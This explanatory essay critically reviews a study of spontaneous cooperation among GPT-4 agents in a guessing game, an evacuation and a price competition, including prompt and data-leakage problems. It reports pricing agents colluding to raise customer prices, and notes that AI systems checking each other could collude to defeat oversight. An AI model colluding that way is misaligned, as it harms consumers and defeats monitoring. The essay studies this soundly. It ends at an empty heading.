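# "Shall We Team Up": spontaneous cooperation among competing LLM agents

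## What the study asked and how its simulations work

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can act as an agent when a program describes a situation to it, asks for a choice, carries out that choice and then describes the new situation. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) set copies of one LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4, against each other in three simulated settings: a number-guessing contest, a price competition between two firms, and an escape from a room after an earthquake. The researchers did not instruct the agents to cooperate. They mainly claim that the agents gradually came to do so anyway, and that the agents' behaviour closely matched human data.

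The study belongs to social simulation, which uses computer models to explain patterns in groups of people. A standard method in this field is agent-based modelling, in which a researcher writes simple rules for many simulated individuals, lets them interact and watches what the group does. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which a few rules of interaction are enough to produce segregated communities. Smart Agent-Based Modeling (SABM) was motivated by the difficulty of representing conversation and common sense with such rules. *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes the framework at length. SABM replaces the rules with an LLM, so the researcher describes the situation in ordinary language and the LLM generates the behaviour.

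However, an LLM also tends to do what its prompt says. Many simulations rely on detailed instructions to make agents behave in a humanlike way, which makes it unclear whether researchers have discovered anything. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of LLM social simulations, describes a simulation of how fake news spreads in which the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the human habit of favouring claims that fit existing beliefs. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%, which means that much of the apparent social behaviour had come from agents following the prompt.

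Wu and colleagues wanted agents that start without a script and work out what to do from the history of their own interactions. They chose competitive settings because they assumed agents would not naturally cooperate there at first, so any cooperation that appeared later must have come from something in the interaction.

### What counts as spontaneous

"Shall We Team Up" defines spontaneous cooperation as cooperation that arises without any explicit instruction or prompt telling the agents to cooperate. Agents with different or even conflicting goals must also choose to cooperate because they realise during the interaction that it benefits them.

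Cooperation therefore does not count as spontaneous if it comes from inside the model, either because its developers trained it to be agreeable and helpful or because it had already learned how such situations turn out. It also does not count if it comes from the prompt, whether through a direct instruction ("you may cooperate") or a keyword such as "price war" that reveals what the simulation is about.

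"Shall We Team Up" includes its prompts in an appendix, so readers can check whether they follow the rule. The pricing prompt follows it fairly well. It tells each firm to maximise its own profit and lets the two firms discuss any topic that might help them do so. An earlier version, in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (Han, Wu and Xiao, 2023), was more suggestive. It told agents that the pricing game was "not a zero-sum game" and that the goal was not to beat the other player. The 2024 prompt omits this hint. The evacuation prompt is harder to reconcile with the definition. It invites agents to share their feelings and to say which exit looks best for a quick escape, and the study then counts such information sharing as cooperation.

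The rule about trained-in values and prior knowledge is a much bigger problem, because it concerns why an agent acted, and the simulation records only what the agent did and said. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises this difficulty about a different simulation, by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, in which randomly paired LLM agents earn points for picking the same symbol and a whole population ends up sharing one. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules of that game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup looked familiar. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew the best move after a success, but fewer could predict how the game would end. An agent can make exactly the same moves whether it works out a convention for itself or acts out what it has read about conventions.

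Flint Ashery and colleagues, in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), answered that a model's recognising a game does not prove that it is playing from memory, since it may know the literature and still take the prompt literally. They conceded that this is difficult to test conclusively. Their stronger argument was specific to their own game, in which no symbol is better than any other, so the agents could not have learned from the training data which one to settle on. They noted that games with a known best strategy are more vulnerable to data leakage.

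By that standard, two of the three settings in *Shall We Team Up* look vulnerable. The paper lists the guessing game and the pricing game as having analytical solutions, meaning that a theorist can calculate the answer, though for the guessing game this requires an assumption about how the other players reason. The pricing game has some protection because the prompt does not give the firms the formula that links prices to demand, so they cannot calculate the most profitable joint price. They could still know, from any economics textbook in the training data, that two rivals earn more when neither undercuts the other.

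Wu and colleagues answer that agents with a cooperative mindset or the solution in memory would have cooperated from the start, whereas cooperation built up over rounds of talk or play. This is reasonable evidence against the simplest kind of recall. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, in which an agent recalls that collusion is profitable but still needs time to find the right price and see whether its rival will cooperate. A trained disposition to be agreeable could also take a few rounds of conversation to have an effect.

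Later evidence suggests that models often recognise what an experiment is testing. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six recent models the instructions from 576 simulation studies and asked them to infer the purpose of each experiment. They were correct in 65.2% of cases. In about 63% of the studies of markets and prices, and about 73% of the studies of evacuations and other crises, at least three of the six models identified the purpose. In a pilot with older models, the average recognition rate was 50.8%. The paper concludes that the problem grows with capability, though the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers. GPT-4 may have recognised less than its successors do, but the design of *Shall We Team Up* provides no way to measure how much it recognised.

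### How a round works

All three simulations run on SABM and follow the same loop. An LLM keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to include the task description and the relevant history of what the agents have said and decided in every prompt. Each round has four phases.

1. **Communication.** Agents speak one after another, and those who speak later can see what the earlier ones said. The program shuffles the order every round so that nobody always has the last word.
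2. **Planning.** Each agent forms a strategy in light of the conversation and its past strategies. This is a general direction, such as wanting the price to go up.
3. **Action.** Each agent turns its strategy into a concrete move: a number, a price or a step across the floor.
4. **Update.** The program works out the consequences (who won, what each firm earned, who got out) without calling the LLM at all.

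The simulations depart from this template in some ways. In the pricing game, agents plan before they communicate, to match earlier experiments with human subjects. In the guessing game, each agent gives its strategy and its number in a single reply. In each round of the evacuation, an agent has only a 20% chance of talking and reconsidering its exit; otherwise it keeps moving according to its latest plan. This limit is meant to stop agents from talking constantly and repeatedly changing their minds.

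The guessing game is a version of the Keynesian beauty contest, in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The pricing game is a Bertrand competition, a market model in which firms set prices and demand depends on those prices. In the evacuation, a crowd on a grid has to leave through three exits before time runs out.

| Setting | Agents | Who talks to whom | How often agents decide | Outcome measured |
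|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 24 | Everyone, in a group discussion | Once, after zero to three rounds of talk | Variance of the chosen numbers |
| Pricing game | 2 | The two firms, one-on-one | Every round, for up to 1,200 rounds | Price at which the firms settle |
| Evacuation | 100 | Those within hearing distance | Every round, for up to 50 rounds | Speed of escape and balance between exits |

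"Shall We Team Up" looks for cooperation by examining the chat logs for phrases that suggest it, such as an agent declaring that it agrees with the group's consensus. It also compares the outcomes of each simulation with and without communication.

The chat logs are weaker evidence than the comparison of outcomes. Developers train chat models to be polite and constructive, so agents readily express agreement, and "Shall We Team Up" relies mainly on quoted examples. The comparison of outcomes is a proper experiment, since only the opportunity to talk changes, but it measures the effect of talking. The claim that agents realised the benefits of cooperating needs a further argument about why talking had that effect. "Shall We Team Up" tries to supply part of that argument with extra runs in which agents receive either an instruction to cooperate or a selfish or uncooperative persona (a line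 in the prompt that describes a character or attitude). If uninstructed agents behave differently from agents told to cooperate, then the ordinary prompt is at least not acting as a hidden instruction to cooperate.

### The choice of model

All three case studies ran on gpt-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The only other model in the main results is Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which was used only in the guessing game. The larger Claude 3 Opus would have been difficult to use because, with more than ten players, it could fail to run once the discussion reached three rounds.

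The researchers also tried GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro and Claude 2, but dropped all three after preliminary tests. In the test for the evacuation simulation, a single agent had to find its way to an exit on a small grid. GPT-4 took the shortest route, while the other models took longer or never arrived.

The tests for the other two settings are more problematic. In the guessing game, GPT-3.5 agents picked scattered numbers, and discussion did not make them noticeably more cooperative. In the pricing game, their prices stayed disorderly. The agents may have misunderstood the games, but they also failed to show the effect under study. The study excluded Gemini Pro and Claude 2 from the guessing game on even weaker evidence. When asked for a number, they answered 30 and 33, closer to GPT-3.5's 33 than to GPT-4's 18. Yet 33 was also the most common choice among GPT-4 agents in the main experiment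 when they could not talk, and among the human players used for comparison.

The paper's positive findings come from one version of one model, so they cover much less than the phrase "LLM agents" in its title suggests. The researchers kept that model partly because it behaved in an orderly way when others did not. The only other model they kept did not reproduce GPT-4's steady convergence. Every agent in a run was also a copy of the same model, and *The PIMMUR Principles* warns that identical copies can drift into a consensus that reflects the model's own biases.

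"Shall We Team Up" describes its work as a proof of concept that needs testing on other LLMs. It cites three constraints: rate limits, the amount of text the model could take in, and money. The three case studies cost about $900, $3,000 and $1,000. The paper also acknowledges that it does not provide the datasets or benchmarks needed to support its claim to a new way of testing LLMs' reasoning.

These models have long been superseded. The 2026 audit tested prompts on GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are several generations newer, and there is little reason to assume that they cooperate in the same way. Wu and colleagues make this point in their 2025 paper, citing experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In those experiments, Meta's Llama 2 was more cooperative than people usually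 are, and its successor, Llama 3, was markedly more exploitative.

### From a pricing study to a claim about reasoning

SABM first appeared in August 2023, in the pricing study by Han and colleagues. The longer framework paper followed in November, with a number-guessing game as its tutorial and case studies of evacuation, plea bargaining and price competition. All three settings of *Shall We Team Up* therefore go back to 2023. The framework paper presents it as an advantage that LLM agents can imitate people by drawing on common sense and human-aligned knowledge, but a year later much the same group treated prior knowledge as a contaminant.

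The paper began as a preprint in February 2024 under the title "Shall We Talk". A version for a workshop on agentic markets at ICML 2024, a large machine-learning conference, focused on economic risk. In that version's abstract, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2024, *Shall We Team up*) ask whether LLM agents might collude in markets and offer their methods as a way to detect collusion. The final version came out in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. Its abstract does not mention markets or collusion, and presents the results as a lesson for social scientists about simulating people and as a new way for AI researchers to assess reasoning. The final version raises the regulatory concern mainly in its ethical statement, which suggests that rules might prohibit collusive behaviour when firms use AI in financial markets.

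The change of framing affects how much excluding prior knowledge matters. A competition regulator has little reason to care whether collusion between two pricing agents came from prior knowledge, because customers pay the higher price either way. *The PIMMUR Principles* likewise exempts studies concerned only with whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way. It does not exempt claims about human society or reasoning ability, which come first in the EMNLP version.

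## The guessing game and the evacuation

For about three decades, researchers have used the guessing game to measure how many steps ahead people think. If the other players pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is two-thirds of that, or 33. If the others have all worked this out, the average will be 33 and the best guess is 22. One more step gives 15. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, sets out these steps and notes that people usually stop after one or two. Expert game theorists guess closer to 0, the number these steps approach.

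A player can also reach 0 by ruling numbers out. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 67, so it makes no sense to pick anything higher. If nobody picks a number above 67, the target cannot exceed 44, which rules out every number above 44 as well. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) count 11 such steps before only 0 is left.

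Wu and colleagues ran the game 15 times in each setting. They measured cooperation by the variance of the chosen numbers, which is how far the numbers spread around their average. The variance is zero when all 24 agents pick the same number.

The variance fell as the agents had more rounds of discussion, which Wu and colleagues interpret as agents gradually learning to cooperate. The variance dropped to zero after a single round when the prompt included an instruction to cooperate, and it was larger than under the ordinary prompt when agents had an uncooperative persona. With Claude 3 Sonnet, the variance followed a different curve.

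### What the prize rewards

Whether agreeing on a number counts as cooperation between competitors depends on what happens in a tie. Under the prompt printed in the appendix, every winner receives the full 100 credits, the most anyone can earn. If all 24 agents pick 33, the target is 22, and they all win because they are equally far from it. The same is true of any other number they all pick. No agent therefore gives anything up by keeping to the agreed number.

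Other researchers have instead split the prize equally between tied winners. Barak and Costa-Gomes did this in a laboratory experiment with 72 students, who played in groups of three for £3. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) has a two-player version for LLMs in which a sole winner gets 100 points and tied players get 50 each.

Splitting the prize would have changed the incentives. If all 24 agents picked 33 and shared 100 credits, each would get about 4.2. If one agent picked 22 instead, the average would fall to about 32.5 and the target to about 21.7, so that agent would win all 100 credits.

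| What the agents pick | Every winner gets 100 credits | Winners share 100 credits |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 pick 33 | 100 each | About 4.2 each |
| One picks 22, the other 23 pick 33 | 100 for the one, 0 for the rest | 100 for the one, 0 for the rest |

With a split prize, an agent could profit by undercutting almost any agreement. If players must pick whole numbers, this incentive disappears only once everyone has reached 1 or 0.

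Splitting the prize would not have made the game a good test of cooperation either. The agents would earn 4.2 credits on average whatever they did, so they could agree to share the prize evenly but could not increase the group's total. Cooperation is hardest when a group gains by working together but each member gains even more by cheating. Under the rule in the prompt, the group does gain by working together, since it earns 2,400 credits if everyone agrees and only 100 if one agent wins alone. But no agent gains by cheating, because a lone winner earns no more than it would have under the agreement.

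Agents still need a little trust. If one agent drops from 33 to 22, it leaves the other 23 agents with nothing. It has no financial reason to do this, because it earns the same 100 credits either way, but an agent that suspects someone will do it has a reason to pick a lower number too.

This version of the game therefore tests coordination more than cooperation against self-interest. The agents have to work out that they can all win by picking the same number, and then settle on one. It resembles the symbol-matching game that Flint Ashery and colleagues studied more closely than a contest between rivals. It still requires some reasoning, because the task looks competitive. The agents that were told to cooperate agreed after one round, while the others took longer, which suggests that GPT-4 did not immediately infer that agreeing would benefit every agent.

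Under the payoff rule, agents with the uncooperative persona also had no extra credits to win by refusing to agree, so the larger variance probably reflects agents acting out the character in their prompt. We cannot infer from it how many ordinary agents would break an agreement if doing so earned them extra credits.

The main text of *Shall We Team Up* describes the prize differently from the prompt, as $1 for the player who comes closest. A reader who sees only that description could assume a single prize and a much sharper conflict of interest. The agents saw the prompt, so its rule is the one to use when interpreting their behavior.

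### Why else the variance might fall

Variance has problems even as a measure of coordination, because agents can pick similar numbers without agreeing on anything. Kim gave 28 models the guessing game 50 times under each of three descriptions of their opponents. The models could not talk to each other, yet twelve of them had a median guess of 0 when the prompt said they were playing against other AI models. Those twelve guessed about 20 against humans. GPT-4 also guessed lower against AI models than against humans, although its guesses did not reach 0.

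Teo (2026) gives an even clearer example in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, which tests six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of freely downloadable models. The largest model picked 44.44 almost every time, which is the result of starting from 100 and taking two-thirds twice. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, was about 0.0014. By the measure that Wu and colleagues used, a group of these agents would look almost perfectly cooperative even without communicating.

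Wu and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem because they compare the same model with and without discussion. Discussion clearly affected GPT-4, but we can't tell how from the variance. The agents might have agreed on a number, or they might have explained the steps from 50 to 33 to 22 to each other and all reasoned a little further. If every agent takes one more step, every number shrinks by a third and the variance shrinks to four-ninths of its original value, even if no agent is trying to cooperate. The chat messages are weak evidence for the first explanation.

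The same ambiguity arises with people. Barak and Costa-Gomes found that their students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against two LLMs, mainly because more of them picked 0 against the LLMs. Those who did so said they expected the LLMs to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate, but the numbers alone could not have distinguished these motives.

### The comparison with human players

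Wu and colleagues compared the agents' guesses with those of 61,140 *New York Times* readers, who had played the same game as an online puzzle in August 2015 (The Aperiodical, *New York Times puzzle is pure game theory*, 2015). GPT-4's most common choices matched the readers', with peaks at 33, 50 and 66.

The human pattern seems fairly stable. The blog Wait But Why ran the same kind of poll with its readers, and *Can You Guess What Other Readers Are Guessing?* reports a distribution with a nearly identical shape at most points. The blog readers' average was lower, largely because more of them reasoned all the way down to 1 or 0.

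However, the newspaper's readers guessed without a group discussion. Their answers can show whether GPT-4's guesses look human when agents play alone. But the study's main finding for this game is that the agents converged after talking, and the readers' answers cannot show whether people would converge in the same way.

The match is also less close than it first appears. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025, revised July 2026), several of the same researchers use this comparison as an example of what LLM simulations get wrong. The GPT-4 agents' choices peak in the same places as people's, but the agents picked the numbers between the peaks much less often. Wu and colleagues now classify their own 2024 study as having a realistic average but too little variety. Calling the average realistic is somewhat generous, because two groups can have peaks in the same places and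 still have different averages.

"Shall We Team Up" attributes the missing variety to an "average persona". LLMs learn to predict text from a vast number of people, and training rewards the most common responses while suppressing rare ones. An agent built on an LLM therefore tends to behave like a typical person. Twenty-four copies of it are closer to 24 typical people than to a random sample of 24, some of whom would misunderstand the rules or pick 69 as a joke.

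Differences between people often drive what a group does. A few unusual individuals can start a trend or break up a consensus, and a simulation without them may converge too easily. In the guessing game, the GPT-4 agents may have converged easily partly because they were similar to begin with.

Making the model's output more random does not seem to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues varied GPT-4's temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1.2 and still found less variety than among people. Teo found that a higher temperature spread Qwen's choices more widely around a single peak, whereas human players form several clusters because they reason to different depths. In Teo's experiments, which also included a game about contributing to a shared fund, combining agents with different models, settings and prompts worked better. It raised a measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared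 with 0.200 for people.

The position paper also examines 21 LLM simulation studies, including the 2024 one. Fourteen compared their results with some form of human evidence. All 14 checked whether average behaviour matched, but only nine checked whether the variety did, and most of those found less variety than in people. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting variety alongside averages. Where variety is too low, they advise limiting claims to broad patterns in group behaviour and avoiding claims about exact proportions or the paths of individual agents.

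By that standard, it is reasonable to claim that discussion brings GPT-4 agents' guesses closer together. The 2024 abstract's claim that the findings "align closely with human behavioral data" is too strong, at least for this game.

As a rule of thumb, they also suggest asking whether the research question would still have an answer if every agent behaved like the average person. If not, current LLMs may be unsuitable. The position paper places the 2024 study among those that need little variety, but the guessing game does not fit well there because its measure of cooperation is the spread of the agents' choices. If every agent picked the average number, the variance would be zero from the start, leaving nothing to study.

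### The evacuation

In the evacuation, the 100 agents start on a 33-by-33 grid. When choosing an exit, they consider their physical and mental condition and how crowded their surroundings are. Their interests partly conflict, because an agent that tells others about a clear exit may then have to queue there. The researchers ran each setting five times.

The researchers compared agents that could not talk, agents that could, and agents that could talk but had a selfish persona. The table shows the average number of agents that had escaped by selected rounds.

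| Round | No talk | Talk | Talk, selfish persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 51.2 | 48.8 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| 30 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 87.4 |
| 40 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| 50 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents generally escape more quickly when they communicate and more slowly when they are uncooperative. The differences between runs with and without communication are very small. By the end of five runs with 100 agents each, an average of 99.8 agents per run had escaped without communication, or 499 of 500 in total, compared with all 500 with communication.

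The gap was larger midway through, reaching almost four agents per run at round 30. But the agents who could talk were behind at round 15 and again, very slightly, at round 40. The full results, which give a figure for every fifth round, imply that agents took about 16.5 rounds on average to escape without talking and about 16.2 with it, so talking saved roughly a third of a round.

The table has no error bars, so readers cannot tell how much the results varied between runs. With only five runs per setting, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. One agent stuck in a corner would be enough to produce the final gap.

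The results for the selfish agents are more consistent. They did worse than the ordinary talking agents in every row of the full table, took about 17 rounds on average, and left five of 500 evacuees inside. Taken at face value, one line about an agent's character had a bigger effect than the ability to communicate. This shows that GPT-4 responds to a description of its character, but not that agents without such a description discover the benefits of cooperating.

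The agents that talked also used the three exits more evenly, which makes sense if they were telling each other about crowding. This is probably better evidence than the escape times that talking affected what they did. But it is weak evidence of spontaneous cooperation, because the prompt invites agents to recommend exits, and an agent that hears about a queue has a selfish reason to go elsewhere.

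The simulated crowd may also differ from a real one in how much individuals vary. According to the position paper, personas in the group's 2023 version of the evacuation produced differences between groups of agents, but individual agents took surprisingly similar paths. A real crowd would presumably include more people who freeze, turn back for someone or follow a stranger.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the evacuation needs better measures of cooperation. One option would be to remove the hint about exits from the prompt and record whether agents still give accurate information when they could lose their place in the queue by doing so.

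## The pricing game

In the pricing game, unlike the guessing game, an agent can gain by breaking an agreement. Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time each round, and some customers move to whichever firm is cheaper. Both firms do well if both charge a high price, but either can do better by undercutting the other.

The 2024 study gives 6 as the competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price alone, and 8 as the cartel price, which maximises the firms' joint profit. Han and colleagues, who ran the pricing game in 2023, printed a demand formula that produces exactly these two prices. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, then firm 1 sells this many units:

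q₁ = 1400 − 200p₁ + 100p₂

Firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. Firm 1 loses 200 sales when it raises its price by 1 and gains 100 when firm 2 raises its price by 1. Each unit costs 2 to make, so firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 2) × q₁.

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 7 | 7 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
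| 8 | 8 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 3,613 | 3,125 |
| 6.5 | 8 | 4,050 | 2,700 |

Firm 1's most profitable reply to firm 2's price, p₂, is 4.5 + p₂/4. If firm 2 charges 6, the best reply is also 6, so neither firm gains by changing its price. If firm 2 charges 8, the best reply is 6.5. Firm 1 then earns 450 more than if it also charged 8, and firm 2 earns 900 less.

Because the game repeats, firm 2 can make this price cut unprofitable. If firm 2 responds by charging 6 and firm 1 ends up at 6 too, each firm earns 3,200 a round instead of 3,600. After two such rounds, firm 1 has lost 800, more than it gained by cheating. A cartel can hold together if each firm expects a response like this.

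A price of 7 is a fairly safe compromise. It gives the firms three-quarters of the extra profit they could get from a full cartel, and a firm that undercuts the other gains at most about 113. Two firms that cannot talk to each other have little reason to risk a higher price.

The 2024 paper calls the two products homogeneous, meaning identical, but that does not fit its benchmark prices. If the products were identical, every customer would buy from the cheaper firm, and the firms would undercut each other until the price reached the cost of 2. A competitive price of 6 is possible only because some customers will pay extra for the product they prefer. Han and colleagues tried a version with identical products, and their agents settled only slightly above 2. That run started at 2, so the agents may have stayed close to where they began.

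### What the agents did

Wu and colleagues ran each setting five times, for up to 1,200 rounds. Agents that could not talk settled on prices near 7 by about round 400. The researchers interpret this as tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Agents that could talk agreed on prices within 30 rounds, and their prices gradually approached 8. This is explicit collusion, the kind that competition law usually targets. When the prompt also told agents to cooperate, they reached a high price sooner and held it more steadily.

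Talking had a much clearer effect here than in the evacuation. The firms gained little from it, since raising their prices from 7 to 8 adds less than 3% to each firm's profit, but their customers would pay 14% more.

In 2023, Han and colleagues found that prices moved around more when agents could talk than when they couldn't, but drifted upwards. The talking agents often discussed small price changes before making them, which seemed to make a price war less likely, so both firms kept experimenting. Han and colleagues also report that talking agents formed stable collusion within 50 rounds, compared with more than 300 for silent ones. Their definition of stable collusion is generous, though, because any steady price between 6 and 8 counts, even one barely above the competitive level.

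In the 2024 study, prices stayed between 7 and 8 when the researchers cut off the conversation after round 400. The agents may have no longer needed to talk, but in the 2023 version they could also still read strategies they had written while they were talking. The program showed each agent up to 20 of its own past strategies, covering the previous 400 rounds, and the 2023 cut-off test ran for only 200 rounds after the conversation stopped.

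### The comparison with reinforcement learning

"Shall We Team Up" (2024) reports that its LLM agents converged in about 400 rounds, whereas an older kind of pricing program needed 2,000. Wu and colleagues had already made this comparison in their 2023 framework paper.

But the original article, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), reports that its programs took 850,000 rounds on average to converge at the midpoint of the settings tested. Across the whole range, convergence took between about 400,000 rounds and several million. A run counted as finished only when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds, so no run could have finished in 2,000.

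Their programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Each program kept a table of estimates of how profitable each price would be, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries, and a program updated only one of them per round. The programs chose prices at random at first and did so less often over time.

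By the correct figure, GPT-4 is about 2,000 times as fast as Q-learning, not five. This ratio somewhat overstates the practical difference, because the two studies define convergence differently and the Q-learning programs began to raise prices long before they met the stopping test. Q-learning is also slow by design. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs.

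Still, the size of the gap casts some doubt on the claim that GPT-4 agents learned to cooperate from their interactions alone. A Q-learning program starts with no information about markets, while GPT-4 has already learned about prices, demand and competition from its training data. This is an obvious explanation for much of GPT-4's head start.

The speed also matters for real markets. According to *Convergence to collusion*, the 2020 experiments took about a million steps to converge. If firms changed their prices every hour, that would take about 114 years, while 400 rounds would take less than 17 days.

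The GPT-4 agents and the Q-learning programs colluded to a similar degree. In the main experiments by Calvano and colleagues, the Q-learning programs captured between 70% and 90% of a cartel's extra profit. GPT-4 agents that charge 7 capture 75%. But when the products were identical, the Q-learning programs still captured more than 77%, while the GPT-4 agents in the 2023 run priced barely above cost.

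Both studies mainly concern markets with two firms, where collusion is easiest. When Calvano and colleagues added a third firm, the share fell from 85% to 64%, and with a fourth it fell to 56%. They also cite a review of experiments with people, which found that tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. The 2024 study did not test markets with more than two firms.

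High prices alone do not prove collusion, as Calvano and colleagues point out. Firms might charge too much because they failed to notice that a price cut would be profitable. To rule this out, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could respond to a cut, prices fell close to the competitive level.

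The 2024 study has no comparable test of enforcement, so a price of 7 could reflect a mutual threat or an opportunity that both agents missed. The 2023 papers contain some evidence of a threat. Strategy notes from one run show both agents raising prices at round 101. At round 121, firm 2 lowered its price because its sales had been falling, and firm 1 later followed. The price war was over by round 201. But under the demand formula, even a firm with no interest in collusion should respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price a quarter as much. Only a larger cut would look like punishment, and the notes are not enough to tell whether that happened.

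### Lines missing from the prompt

The 2023 and 2024 versions of the game used the same GPT-4 model and the same benchmark prices, and in both, prices were near 7 without talk and near 8 with it. The printed prompts differ, however. The 2023 prompt included the hint that the game was not zero-sum and encouraged agents to "actively explore your price to get more profit". The prompts printed with the 2024 study omit both.

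The line about exploring had a large effect. When Han and colleagues left it out in runs where the agents could not talk, the agents rarely tried new prices, and prices barely moved. Wu and colleagues describe these agents as satisfied with their current situation. In another test, the researchers encouraged agents to adjust prices "aggressively" to get more profit. Those agents reacted to even small price cuts, and periods of collusion alternated with price wars.

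All of these prompts ask for profit, and none tells agents to cooperate. Yet a small change in wording determined whether the agents barely changed their prices, settled on a high price or kept competing. This makes it hard to attribute GPT-4's cooperation to the market situation alone. At least in 2023, it also required a particular attitude, which the researchers supplied in the prompts.

The same may apply to the 2024 results, depending on which prompts those agents saw. In both studies, the conversation runs lasted up to 1,200 rounds, and the researchers cut off communication after round 400. The 2023 framework paper also reports five runs for each setting. It is therefore plausible that the 2024 study reused some earlier runs, but the overlap does not prove it, since researchers who repeat their own experiment would normally keep the same settings. At least some of the 2024 runs appear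 to be new, because the 2023 papers do not report any pricing runs with an instruction to cooperate.

If Wu and colleagues reran everything with the prompts they printed, the result is more robust than the 2023 tests suggest, but it would need explaining why prices now rose without any encouragement to explore. If they reused the old runs, the agents received two nudges that the 2024 paper doesn't show. The code for both studies is public, so a good first step would be to compare the prompts each program sends.

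### Whether a slow rise shows learning

Wu and colleagues take the gradual rise in prices as a sign of learning, since agents relying on prior knowledge would have cooperated at once. But the agents didn't have the demand formula, so even one that knew all about cartels would have had to search for the best joint price.

This search can be quick. Suppose both firms charge 2 and firm 1 sells 1,200 units. When firm 1 raises its price to 3 and firm 2 stays at 2, firm 1's sales fall to 1,000. In another round, firm 1 charges 2 and firm 2 charges 3, and firm 1 sells 1,300. If firm 1 assumes that its sales depend linearly on the two prices, those three rounds are enough to recover the formula and calculate that both firms should charge 8. GPT-4 took hundreds of rounds, so it probably was not doing this calculation. A better reasoner might propose 8 almost immediately, and that would look like prior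 knowledge under the researchers' argument.

Part of the rise in prices also has nothing to do with cooperation. In most of the 2023 runs, both firms started at a price of 2, where they earned no profit. Even fierce competitors would have raised their prices to 6. Han and colleagues also ran a version in which the two products did not compete, so each firm was effectively a monopolist. Those agents had nobody to cooperate with, but they too had to raise their prices from 2 to 8.

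Agents that have already learned to collude can still need time to coordinate with a new rival. Calvano and colleagues paired trained Q-learning programs with new partners. The share of cartel profit the programs captured dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered over thousands of rounds, which was less than a tenth of the original learning time.

The design of the simulation further slows the rise in prices. In the 2023 version, an agent saw detailed results for only the last 20 rounds. Every 20 rounds, the program also gave it averages from up to 400 earlier rounds and asked it to revise its strategy. By round 400, an agent had reconsidered its strategy only about 20 times. Memory and planning also affect how far prices rise. Without the planning step, prices settled at about 6.3 instead of 7, and the firms captured little more than a quarter of the extra profit a cartel would earn.

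The best evidence for the researchers' view comes from the agents they told to cooperate. These agents also had to find the right price, so the time they needed roughly shows how long the search takes. Ordinary agents were slower and less steady. Some of that difference could be the time they needed to work out that cooperation is profitable, but it could also be the time they needed to trust a rival, which an agent might need even if it already knew that cartels are profitable. Putting the demand formula in the prompt would help separate these explanations by removing the search.

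The agents clearly learned something during the game, since they noticed changes in sales and profit and adjusted their prices accordingly. But they may also have relied heavily on prior knowledge. In their 2023 framework paper, the researchers describe the pricing agents as using "domain knowledge", including microeconomics, a description they got by asking the model what the game required.

Later work with the same approach also suggests that the model's background matters. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, also found that LLM agents in a two-firm market kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. Outcomes differed between their English and Portuguese simulations. Translating a prompt does not change what a firm earns from a price cut, so the difference probably came from how the model interpreted the wording or from what it had learned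 in each language.

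## Whether AI agents collude, and whether they cooperate when asked

AI agents may cooperate in ways that harm the public, as two firms' pricing agents do when they keep prices high. They may also fail to cooperate when people need them to, for example by withholding useful information in an emergency. "Shall We Team Up" is relevant to both problems because it counts high prices and shared tips about exits as cooperation.

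In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They divide failures to cooperate into miscoordination, where agents have the same goal, and conflict, where their goals differ. Their main example of collusion is markets, and they cite real-world evidence from Germany, where profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017. Collusion also matters for AI safety, because several proposed safety methods use one AI system to check another, and the check fails if the two collude.

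### Testing for enforcement

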